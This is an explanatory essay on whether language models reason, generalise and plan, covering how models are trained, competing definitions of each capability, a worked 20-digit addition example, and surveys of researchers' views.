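# Do language models reason, generalise and plan? What researchers believe and why they disagree

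## The question and the background it needs

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Researchers disagree about whether these models reason, generalise (succeed on problems unlike those in their training data) and plan. They disagreed when the models got simple sums wrong, and they still disagree now that a mathematician working with Claude, Anthropic's model, has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was the most famous open problem in mathematics until November 2026. So the disagreement can't be only about how well the models perform. Part of it is about what happens inside them, which is easier to follow if you know how developers make these models.

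### How developers train a language model

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and every connection between two units has a strength called its weight. Text enters as numbers, each layer transforms them, and the last layer outputs a prediction. An algorithm sets the weights by changing them slightly whenever the prediction is off, and no programmer writes rules for grammar or arithmetic.

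The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, divides the development of a model into stages, of which pre-training uses the most computing power. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and about 6.6 bits for a probability of 1/100. Training reduces the average penalty. To produce new text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network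 again.

A network can lower the penalty by getting better at logic, even though nothing in the penalty refers to truth or logic. For example, the last line of a worked sum is easier to predict if the network can do the sum. It is also easier to predict if the network has seen the same sum before, or many similar ones. Neither the penalty nor a correct answer distinguishes these two cases, and much of the disagreement about reasoning comes from this.

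Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Developers then refine it by training it on selected examples of good answers or by using reinforcement learning, in which they reward some outputs and penalise others. Some reinforcement learning bases the rewards on human preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses answers that a program can check, and it accounts for much of what the models can now do in mathematics and code. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem with a known answer, or at a programming task with a set of tests. A program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the algorithm changes the weights to make text like the successful attempts more probable. Nobody has to read the attempts, so developers can do this on an enormous scale.

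In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final answer, so an attempt that reaches the right number through muddled reasoning gets the same reward as a clean derivation. The method also needs something to check the answer against, and there is much less of that for a legal opinion or a business plan than for a proof.

### Chains of thought and reasoning models

In 2022 researchers found that language models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems when the prompt included worked examples, or just an instruction to think step by step. The text a model writes before its final answer is called its chain of thought. According to *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first model trained to write a chain of thought without such prompts. Language models trained this way are called reasoning models.

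Bengio and colleagues give an example adapted from real responses. A riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until it drowns. A model without a chain of thought immediately answers "sugar cube" and then justifies the answer line by line, including the claim that a white cube looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model first goes through the clues, tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the correct answer, a coffee bean. But its chain of thought has a gap near the end, where one sentence states that the pencil and the candle fit well, for a reason that makes little sense, and the next states that the coffee bean fits better.

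Writing extra text before answering helps a model partly because it allows more computation. A network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that writes a thousand tokens before answering has done far more computation than one that answers straight away, and it can use what it has written as a kind of scratch paper. Consistent with this, Bengio and colleagues show that a model named s1 scores higher on competition mathematics and doctoral-level science questions as it gets more computing time per answer. The gain doesn't depend on the text accurately reporting what the network computes, and researchers have had to test separately whether the text is accurate.

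### Scaffolds, agents and benchmarks

Few people use a model without a scaffold, which is ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory or checks on its output. A scaffold can also let the model work as an agent, in a loop. The model writes a request, such as to open a web page or run a program. The scaffold carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. The loop ends when the task is finished or the budget runs out.

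The scaffold makes it harder to judge the model itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, relies on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. If the system produces a valid proof, the success is partly due to the checker, which rejects invalid ones. Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, made this point to Quanta Magazine about many of the best current systems. But OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck told the magazine that the company's May 2026 solution of the unit distance problem, a well-known question in geometry, came from the model's own chain of thought, without Lean.

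Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a set of undergraduate-level exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and above 80% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Such scores can mislead because many models may have been trained on the test questions, a problem known as contamination that most developers neither track nor disclose. Even without contamination, a score may be a poor guide to performance outside the test. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, an agent wrote code that worked, but people still had to put a lot of effort into it before a real project could use it.

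Popular accounts can also change the results they report. In 2025 the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, on 67 mathematical problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known solution for 23 of them and matched it for 36, so it fell short on the other eight. The July essay in the same magazine says that AI rediscovered or improved the solutions to all 67.

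### The dispute in late 2026

Nobody in the dispute denies that the models produce correct results, or that some of these are new. The nearest thing to an exception is the Association for Human Mathematics, which objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no mathematician could confirm the proof's 17 million lines of Lean with full certainty, or even claim to understand them. Within a day, independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers over the code and found every step valid, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The objection about understanding remains, but it concerns what people can learn from the proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede object to calling it a proof at all, because their definition requires a proof to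 give humans insight.

Even when a model's answers are correct, researchers dispute what process produces them. In Quanta Magazine's podcast *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (August 2026), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains why right answers don't settle this. A student who has memorised a textbook solution can reproduce it perfectly but be lost when the teacher alters the problem a little, which Mitchell calls performance without competence. Proposals for language models range from Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval", the recombining of similar training examples, to Bubeck's statement that the model "is reasoning like a human would". The Yale linguist Tom McCoy holds that large models grasp symbolic structure from their data, according to Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026).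 One could test these proposals by giving a model problems that are less like its training data but no harder. A model that retrieves should get worse, while one that applies a general procedure should mostly keep its accuracy.

Evidence about how far the ability extends goes out of date fastest. The best-known sceptical result is from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Farajtabar, 2025), which reported in June 2025 that reasoning models' accuracy on puzzles collapsed completely beyond a certain complexity. By July 2026 Bubeck was attributing this to a training quirk in now-obsolete models and saying that OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed, including sceptics, accepted that failures in small open models may not carry over to the newest products. Judgements about mathematics have changed just as quickly. In May 2026 *AI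 is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) still described the systems as mostly rehashing techniques from the literature. Six months later *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) said that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest mental endeavour.

We cannot tell from either judgement how the ability carries over to fields where a machine cannot check the answer. Mitchell adds that it is hard to say what transfer to a new domain would mean for a model trained on nearly everything people have written about mathematics.

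The remaining disagreement is about words. Two researchers can agree on every test score, and even on the likely mechanism, and still disagree about whether to call what a model does "reasoning". Related words are no easier to define. Mitchell recalls a talk at her institute in which a philosopher split "understanding" into 25 types.

### Wishful mnemonics

The worry about such words is older than language models. In April 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott published *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, a short, funny attack on the habits of his own field, in a newsletter for AI researchers. He described AI as having always been on the border of respectability and ridiculed three mistakes, all of which he admitted to making, as Jocelyn Ireson-Paine later noted. One of them is the wishful mnemonic, in which a programmer names part of a program after the ability he hopes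 it has.

McDermott gave the example of a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". Until the researcher has shown that the loop understands something, he is begging the question, and he is more likely to fool himself than anyone else. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead, then seeing whether the researcher could convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

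Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extended the warning from programs to benchmarks. Researchers had given their tests names such as the "General Language Understanding Evaluation" and the "RACE Reading Comprehension Dataset". When machines outscored the people who took the same tests (typically paid online workers), headlines reported that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The tests covered only a narrow version of the skill, and many of them let a machine score well through statistical shortcuts. Mitchell argues that such terms mislead the public and can shape how experts think without their noticing, even if engineers use them as shorthand and know what they mean by them.

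"Reasoning model" and "chain of thought" are names of this kind. Kambhampati's group prefers the term "intermediate tokens". But a name chosen in hope can turn out to be accurate, and McDermott's remedy allows for that, since G0034 can have its old name back if someone shows that it does part of what we mean by understanding. His warning puts the burden of proof on whoever uses the word, but a badly chosen name is not evidence that the ability is missing.

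### Why the answer matters

People act on claims about what the models can do. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such safety assessments, and decisions to deploy a model with little supervision, are only as good as the inference from test results to ability. In mathematics a checker catches the errors, but a hospital or a ministry often has none and has to rely on the model reaching its answers in a way that will also work for the next case. Forecasts depend on the same inference, and some have overestimated AI while others have underestimated it. Mitchell recalls that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would take over radiologists' jobs within five years because it read scans so well;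 ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues listed mathematics that requires novel insight among things that most experts agreed AI could not do, and that was out of date before the year ended.

To judge whether a language model has a capability, someone must define what would count as having it, test the model, and draw a conclusion from the scores. Researchers then form opinions, which surveys collect, and somebody publishes a claim.

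## What counts as reasoning, generalisation and planning

Suppose a system adds 20-digit numbers almost perfectly but gets most 40-digit sums wrong. Given the same scores, one researcher may say that it can add and another that it only imitates adding, because they use different definitions. Some definitions concern only the system's answers, while others also concern how it produces them. Definitions also differ in how good the answers have to be.

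Published definitions often leave both points open. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) quotes a survey by Huang and Chang, which first defines reasoning as a process that uses evidence, arguments and logic, then allows an informal kind that relies on intuition and common sense. The paper concludes that what people mean by reasoning "is not clear at all".

### Behaviour and process

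Under a behavioural definition, a system has a capability if it performs the relevant tasks correctly, however it produces its answers. A process definition also requires the system to produce them in a certain way, for example by applying a rule.

The case for judging reasoning by behaviour is that judging it by internal workings looks like prejudice. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines that we meet Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then find that their minds work quite differently from ours. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this that the Martians aren't intelligent. We also judge every day that other people are reasoning, based on what they say and do.

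Block nevertheless argues that behaviour isn't enough. He considers a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever someone types. Only finitely many conversations are short enough to type in an hour, so a very large team could in principle write out all those in which one party always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. Each time the judge types another sentence, the machine picks a stored conversation that matches the whole exchange so far and prints the next sentence. The machine meets the definition, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

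The obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. Block roughly estimates that it would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates 10⁴⁰⁰ entries for conversations of just 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000. Block replies that a claim about what intelligence is must hold in every possible case, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could build the machine. That reply works against a definition, but it is less useful against a real system. Even a language model with trillions of weights is far too small to hold such a table, so if it answers a very wide range of questions well, it must be using a more compact method. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the point on a small scale with a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so doesn't give 13 × 13.

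A behaviourist could repair the definition by requiring that the answers not come from an exponentially large store. Block replies that this is a condition on what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adds it has accepted the process view. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later defence of the behavioural side, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. Block's argument rules out only one way of producing answers and leaves open which other ways are good enough.

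The argument for a process definition is that correct answers can come from a source that won't be available next time. Block describes a man named Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. If one of the grandmasters left, Jones would have no moves to copy, so predicting how well he will play in future requires knowing how he chooses his moves. It is hard to say which process should count, because a strict definition may exclude people as well as machines.

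### Reasoning

Philosophers usually divide inference into three types, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives examples of each. In deduction, if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. If all As are Bs and this is an A, then this is a B. Induction relies on observed frequencies. If 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, we infer that she speaks both. Abduction infers whatever would best explain the evidence. If Tim and Harry ended their friendship after a row, but someone has just seen them jogging together, we infer that they have made up.

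Someone can reach a true conclusion through invalid reasoning. For example, every statement in the argument "some mammals live in the sea, whales are mammals, so whales live in the sea" is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Replacing whales with cows keeps the premises true but makes the conclusion false. The argument "all fish can fly, salmon are fish, so salmon can fly" is valid, but it has a false premise and a false conclusion. A test that marks only the final answer would accept the first argument and reject the second.

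With induction and abduction, even a sensible inference from true premises can lead to a false conclusion. Louise may be one of the 4 per cent. Tim and Harry may be former business partners settling their accounts while out running, and if you learn this, you lose your reason to think that they are friends again. To be fair, we should judge such inferences by what the evidence supported at the time.

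Definitions of reasoning as a process vary a lot in what they require. Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define reasoning as "the process of drawing conclusions based on available information", and distinguish it from performance, meaning how often the conclusions are right. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, use a stricter definition. They define reasoning as a search in which the system moves from the question through a series of intermediate states, chooses each step based on the state it has reached, and stops when that state passes a test. The route and the number of steps therefore depend on the problem.

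Much of what is used to test reasoning doesn't require it. One benchmark question asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, which only requires recall. Another asks where Sammy might go if he "wanted to go to where the people were", and a system can pick "populated areas" just because it is associated with "people". Nwadike and colleagues contrast these with a question about a flawed argument for preschool programmes, which requires working out how each of four options would affect the argument. They also say that practice can change whether a question requires reasoning. The fourth mathematics problem of a given type may take reasoning, but by the 10,001st, something like muscle memory may be enough.

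*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) sets an even stricter standard. It doesn't count a good hunch as reasoning unless the system can establish from first principles that the hunch is correct. Kambhampati gives the example of the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The answers may have revealed something about the first candidates who were asked, but a correct answer now mostly shows that the candidate has read lists of interview questions.

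At the lenient end, *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) argues that a model which imitates thinking out loud, tests the paths it has written and revises them is doing a form of reasoning, though a brittle one. Kempt and Lavie would ask whether this reasoning is human-level rather than whether it is human-like. They also think induction and abduction come easily to language models, which learn from examples, but they treat deduction as contested.

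If only the valid application of rules to any content counts as reasoning, as the strict definitions say, then people often don't reason when they appear to. Mondorf and Plank review studies in which language models and people fall for the same logical fallacies, and in which a problem's subject matter influences both even though it has no bearing on the logic. On questions designed to have a tempting wrong answer, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave that answer less often than people did. Nwadike and colleagues can accept a conclusion like this, because they follow Descartes in treating immediate insight as a separate ability and don't claim that all good thinking is reasoning. It is a bigger problem for anyone who argues that models don't reason because they rely on familiar patterns, since people rely on them too.

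### Generalisation

Generalisation has a more exact definition. Call the training distribution P. It fixes how likely each problem, with its correct answer, is to turn up in training. Let Q be the distribution of problems that the system meets in a test or in use. The loss ℓ measures how bad an answer is, and in the simplest case it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected error of a system h under Q is then

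R(h, Q) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)], for problems x with correct answers y that come from Q.

With the 0-or-1 loss, R(h, Q) is the share of problems from Q that the system gets wrong, and R(h, P) is the share from P. *Tropical Attention* (2025) counts a system as generalising out of distribution if R(h, Q) stays comparable to R(h, P). Taken literally, this definition includes a system that guesses at random on both, so it should also require the error to be low.

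Classical learning theory deals with the gap between a system's error on its training examples and its error under P. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the difference between R(h, Q) and R(h, P) is added to this gap and depends on where people use the system. For instance, people may move a medical model from one hospital to another. Sometimes the correct answer to the same question changes, as when a country passes a new law. A model cannot work out the new answer by reasoning unless someone tells it about the change.

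The easiest test uses new samples from P, the distribution the training data came from. For example, a system trains on some three-digit sums and is then tested on others picked in the same way.

The next level of generalisation is handling new combinations of known parts, which researchers also call systematicity. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), a training example applies two transformations to the letters A P P L. The test item P A L P contains the same letters in a new order. The item A P P Y goes further because it contains a letter missing from the training strings.

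Longer problems are a separate case, and "longer" can mean that the text is longer or that the solution takes more steps. *Tropical Attention* also distinguishes longer lists of numbers from larger numbers, because a system may handle one but not the other.

New domains are the most demanding case. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) compares a model's results in esoteric programming languages, which hardly anyone writes in, with its results in mainstream languages.

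All of this assumes that the tester knows P, but outsiders usually don't know it for a language model whose training data covers much of the web. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review, sorted studies by the kind of shift between training and test data, and added a category called "assumed shift" for some studies that fitted none of its three main types.

### Complexity out of distribution

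In *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) propose defining reasoning ability as a kind of generalisation. By their definition, a model can reason if it maintains its performance on problems whose simplest solutions are more complex than any solution in its training data. They call this "complexity out-of-distribution generalisation". For example, a model trained on Roman numerals such as IV and XX would have to read LXXXIX, and one trained on word problems with two arithmetic operations would have to solve problems with eight.

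This differs from handling longer inputs, because a short logic puzzle may need many steps while a long row of the letter a is trivial to process. It also differs from recombining a limited number of familiar parts, because there is no limit to how complex the solution can be. Samiei and colleagues therefore argue that more training data alone isn't enough, since someone can always set a harder problem than any in the data.

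Their formal definition uses conditional Kolmogorov complexity, K(y | x), which is the length of the shortest program that turns a problem x into its solution y. A test problem is out of distribution in computational complexity if its K(y | x) is greater than that of every problem in the training data. Nobody can compute K(y | x) in general, so researchers count something else, such as the number of reasoning steps.

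The formula and the step count can give different results, however, as addition shows. One short program adds any two whole numbers, so K(y | x) stays below a fixed limit however many digits they have. By the formula, a 40-digit sum need not be more complex than a 20-digit one, even though it takes about twice as many steps. Samiei and colleagues probably mean something closer to the step count, since they keep describing longer chains of reasoning, but their equation doesn't measure it.

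Written steps also complicate the picture because a problem can be more complex than anything in training and still consist entirely of familiar steps. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) studies a model that has been trained only on the single steps of a task and must then chain T of them together. The paper proves that the error on the whole task is at most the sum of the errors on the steps, times a factor that grows with the number of tokens per step but not with T. The sum can still grow as the chain gets longer. In the experiments, models did generalise from short problems to long ones, and explicitly tracking the current state was crucial.

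### Planning

Planning has the most precise definition of the three. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025) defines classical planning using a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can be performed, and effects, which change the state. A planning problem adds an initial state and a goal. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state satisfies the goal.

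In an example from *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024), you want to leave through a locked door but don't have your keys with you. The plan "get keys, open door, leave" is valid, but "open door, get keys, leave" isn't, because opening the door requires the keys. A program can check whether a plan is valid, and one impossible action makes the whole plan invalid, however sensible the rest looks. A valid plan can still be wasteful, so finding the shortest or most efficient one is a separate task.

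This definition is behavioural, so a plan copied from a book would meet it. Kambhampati also requires a process in which the planner knows what the actions require and do, and combines that knowledge into a plan that can be carried out, dealing with any interference between its parts. He thinks many papers that credit language models with planning show only that the models have the knowledge of actions. His example is the "wedding plan", which can look complete until someone tries to carry it out exactly as written.

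People use "planning" more loosely when they speak of agents that plan and work for hours. Such an agent might start a software project by writing a list of tasks, do the first, read an error message and rewrite the list. People judge it by whether it gets the job done, without listing the possible states or checking that the task list is a valid plan. Classical planning assumes a world that stays still, with one actor, full information and no surprises, and Nau points out that most real environments don't meet these assumptions. A robot's gripper may slip on a doorknob, or someone may move the object the robot was going to fetch, and the robot then has to notice and recover.

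Completing a task doesn't show that a model can write a valid plan, or the reverse. An agent can finish a project by trial and error without ever having had a plan that would have worked as written. Even a provably valid plan can fail when carried out because it leaves out a physical detail, such as a slippery doorknob. When researchers disagree about whether models can plan, the one who says they can may have watched an agent complete a task, while the one who says they can't may have checked a written plan.

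### How good is good enough

People who agree on what to look at can still disagree about how much of it they need. A single success is enough to show that a system can sometimes do something, and this is the right standard for asking whether it can ever prove an open conjecture. According to Kambhampati, GPT-4 in early 2023 produced correct plans for 30% of the problems in Blocks World, a block-stacking test, so it could solve such problems sometimes but not reliably.

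A claim that a model does a task "reliably" needs to include a success rate, which depends on the length of the task. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. If the claim is that a model does "as well as people", it needs to specify which people, including whether they are experts and whether they can work on paper.

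The most demanding standard allows no errors. In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue that general intelligence must meet this standard, at least for deduction. They want developers to aim for exact learning, which means making the loss small even on the worst possible input. Ordinary training aims only for a small average loss on inputs drawn from the distribution P. If a system fails on one problem in a billion, its average loss is close to 0 but its worst-case loss is 1.

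György and colleagues argue that developers who want reliable deduction should aim for correctness on every input, because one wrong step makes a deduction worthless and the developer of a general-purpose system can't know which problems people will bring to it. A low average error under P gives no assurance about other distributions. They prove that even for some very simple rules, a standard learner will pick up a shortcut that fits P unless it gets carefully chosen examples or an enormous number of them. In their experiment, a small model trained on logic problems with the reasoning written out solved every test problem of the same type and 99.9% of problems from a different distribution. They count that as great progress but still not exact.

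They also cite many failures of leading models on easy problems. That evidence dates from 2025 and earlier, and they admit that newer models often fix reported failures. But success on very hard problems doesn't refute their argument, because a system can solve those and still get some easy ones wrong.

György and colleagues reply to several objections but not to the most natural one, which is that people don't meet the standard. Everyone makes arithmetic mistakes, so if general intelligence required exactness, people wouldn't have it. This objection seems decisive against the strong claim in the paper's subtitle, that exact learning "is essential for general intelligence". It weakens the practical advice less, because a pocket calculator already adds more accurately than any of us and an unlikely error can still be catastrophic.

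One possible defence of human reasoning is that people know the rule and slip only because their attention or memory runs out. Samiei and colleagues argue this about multiplication, and hold that language models merely mimic the procedure. Block allows this kind of argument but points out that it relies on a claim about process, because it separates the part of the mind that applies rules from the part that remembers. Anyone who makes the argument for people should also check whether a model has the rule and fails because it runs out of some other resource.

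### The system that adds 20-digit numbers

Suppose the adding system was trained on sums of up to 20 digits, and it gets 99% of new 20-digit sums right but 20% of 40-digit ones.

A system that adds 20-digit numbers reliably can't be looking up whole sums, because there are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of such numbers. It could be looking up the sum for each column, since two digits, with or without a carried 1, make only 200 cases. But people who add on paper also know their single-digit sums by heart, so this kind of retrieval can't rule out reasoning.

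A small, constant error rate doesn't explain the failures either. If the system made independent errors at the same rate in every column, 99% accuracy over 20 columns would fall only to about 98% over 40. Something else must go wrong with the longer numbers. The system may have learned a routine that is tied to the first 20 positions, or it may have the general rule for carrying but lose its place. Under most process definitions, the first explanation would count against the system and the second arguably wouldn't, but both could produce the same scores.

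*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke to language models. Kripke asked what makes it true that you have always meant addition by "plus". Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Everything you have done then also fits "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Similarly, a model's perfect record on 20-digit sums would fit addition, but it would also fit countless rules that differ from addition at 21 digits. Longer tests would only raise the number of digits at which such rules could differ. But Kripke's puzzle is about people, so it can't show that people have the rule and models don't.

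| Capability | What the definition requires | Does the system qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Right answers to 20-digit sums, reliably | Yes |
| Reasoning | Right answers to sums of any length, reliably | No |
| Reasoning | Any process except looking up whole answers | Yes |
| Reasoning | Applying the general rule for carrying | The scores don't settle it |
| Reasoning | No errors on any input | No, not even at 20 digits |
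| Generalisation | Low error on new samples from P | Yes |
| Generalisation | Low error on new combinations of known digits | Yes, up to 20 digits |
| Generalisation | Low error on longer problems | No |
| Generalisation | Low error on more complex problems, by number of steps | No |
| Generalisation | Low error on more complex problems, by shortest program | Unclear, as 40-digit sums may not be more complex |
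| Generalisation | Low error in new domains | Nobody has tested it |

Whether the system adds as well as people do depends on the conditions. Few people could add two 20-digit numbers in their heads, but most could add two 40-digit numbers with paper and a few minutes. A fair comparison might let the system write out its working too. If it wrote out one column at a time and its score on 40-digit sums rose to 98%, that would be good evidence that it had already learned the rule and that its earlier errors came from losing track of where it was in the calculation.

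## What surveys of researchers have found

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked researchers directly whether current systems reason, generalise out of distribution and plan, and let them answer "it depends". In the nearest one, researchers marked which ingredients of intelligence the systems lack. In others, they judged whether a model could understand language or whether current methods will lead to human-level AI, or predicted what experts will think in 2030. Researchers who answer these surveys may also each define reasoning differently.

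### What researchers think the models lack

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed researchers about what they mean by "intelligence". The survey ran between November 2024 and January 2025 and received 303 complete responses. Starting from a published collection of 72 definitions, the team drew up ten criteria, each with a one-line definition. Respondents ticked the criteria that were relevant to their own use of the word, and also ticked those that current systems "such as ChatGPT" lack.

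The survey defined reasoning as "logical inference", with deduction and abduction as examples, generalisation as "successfully handling new types of data and situations", and planning as "anticipating future events and organizing actions based on a deliberate strategy". The definition of generalisation is behavioural, since it only requires success, while "deliberate strategy" in the definition of planning seems to describe a process. The definition of reasoning could be read either way, so a respondent who ticked it may have meant that models get logic problems wrong, or that they get them right without making logical inferences.

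| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

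Small majorities thought that the systems lacked reasoning, planning and generalisation. Even in a random sample of this size, chance alone could shift each share by five or six percentage points in either direction. The order of the three shares could therefore be due to chance, and the 54% for generalisation is hard to tell from an even split.

The gap between the results for generalisation and problem solving is large enough to be meaningful. Højer and colleagues defined problem solving as "solving specific problems in a familiar domain", and only 32% thought the systems lacked it. Many respondents apparently believed that models can solve familiar problems but not new ones. We would expect this if models rely on what Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, but a model with a general but fragile method would also do better on familiar problems.

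The survey gives a rough minimum for how many researchers denied each ability, but no good estimate of how many affirmed it. The 41% who didn't tick reasoning can't all be counted as people who think the models reason, because 47% didn't tick embodiment either. Embodiment meant being situated in a physical environment, and ChatGPT has no body. Some respondents must have left boxes empty for reasons other than believing the models had the ability, such as haste or thinking the criterion was irrelevant.

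Højer and colleagues instead take the empty boxes as a sign that researchers hesitate to say what current systems cannot do, because more people ticked "relevant" than "lacking" for nine of the ten criteria. This doesn't follow, since someone can consistently think that reasoning is essential to intelligence and that ChatGPT has it. The result for embodiment is better evidence of hesitation.

A large group of respondents thought the systems lacked something that intelligence involves. Since 83% called reasoning relevant to intelligence and 59% said the systems lacked it, at least 42% must have said both. By the same arithmetic, the overlap is at least 40% for generalisation and at least 28% for planning.

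Højer and colleagues asked respondents whether they agreed that current systems are intelligent. They could answer "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree" or "strongly disagree". About 29% chose one of the first two answers, but only 3% agreed strongly, while 31% disagreed strongly. For future systems that use similar technology, agreement rose to about 40% and strong disagreement fell to 16%. The survey also asked which animals and machines on a list were intelligent. Ranked by how many respondents chose them, chatbots such as ChatGPT came between ants and amoebas, slightly ahead of agents that run on the same models.

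### Who is more sceptical

About 56% of students and 48% of postdocs agreed that current systems are intelligent, compared with about 23% of senior researchers. But age or status may matter less than this gap suggests. Cramér's V, which measures the strength of such a link from 0 to 1, was only 0.16. If there were no link, chance would produce one at least this strong about 3% of the time. Højer and colleagues also tested several ways of grouping their respondents, which made a chance finding more likely.

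The link with research field was somewhat stronger, at 0.27. About 86% of computational linguists, who were among the most sceptical, rejected the claim that current systems are intelligent, as did about 73% of those who gave their field as "AI". Cognitive scientists and computational social scientists were more divided, with about 45% accepting it. Human-computer interaction was the only field in which a majority accepted the claim, and it had eight respondents.

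Opinions also varied with what people wanted from their research. Only 16.2% said they aimed to create technology that met their own notion of intelligence, and they were more likely than others to think that current systems were already intelligent. Those who study or criticise technology's effects on society were more likely to disagree strongly that they were. We can't tell whether people set out to build intelligent machines because the models look promising, or come to see promise in the models after years of working on them.

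Although these groups disagreed about the models, Højer and colleagues found no significant difference between fields in the criteria for intelligence people chose, and only minor ones between career stages. This counts against the idea that researchers disagree about the models because they mean different things by intelligence. It doesn't refute it, because, as Højer and colleagues acknowledge, two people can tick "reasoning" and mean different things by it.

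The sample also limits how far the results apply to researchers in general. Højer and colleagues recruited through social media, mailing lists and their own networks. Of the 303 respondents, 240 worked in academia and 59 in industry, with some in both. Most worked in north-western Europe or North America. People who care about the word "intelligence" were probably more likely to take part. A survey of engineers at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, or of researchers in China, might have produced different results.

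### What researchers require of reasoning

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, looked more closely at the word "reasoning". Its 24-member panel on the future of AI research worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and surveyed the society's wider community. Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 53% were in North America (AAAI, 2025). Respondents could skip topics, and slightly over 55% answered the questions about reasoning.

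One question was about which properties a process must have to count as reasoning. The most common answer, chosen by 77.5% of respondents, was the ability to incorporate knowledge, while 72.5% required the ability to provide explanations and 56.9% required several steps. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search, and 44.7% of respondents agreed that it involves one. Only 37.4% required a guarantee that the results are correct, and 23.7% required a formal system and a solver.

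Nearly two thirds of these researchers would therefore reject the strictest definitions, such as György and colleagues' demand for exactness on every input. The panel members who wrote the chapter, including Kambhampati, suggest that the field should do more to explain why formal methods with guarantees matter. They suspect that the popularity of generative AI has made people more content with merely plausible conclusions.

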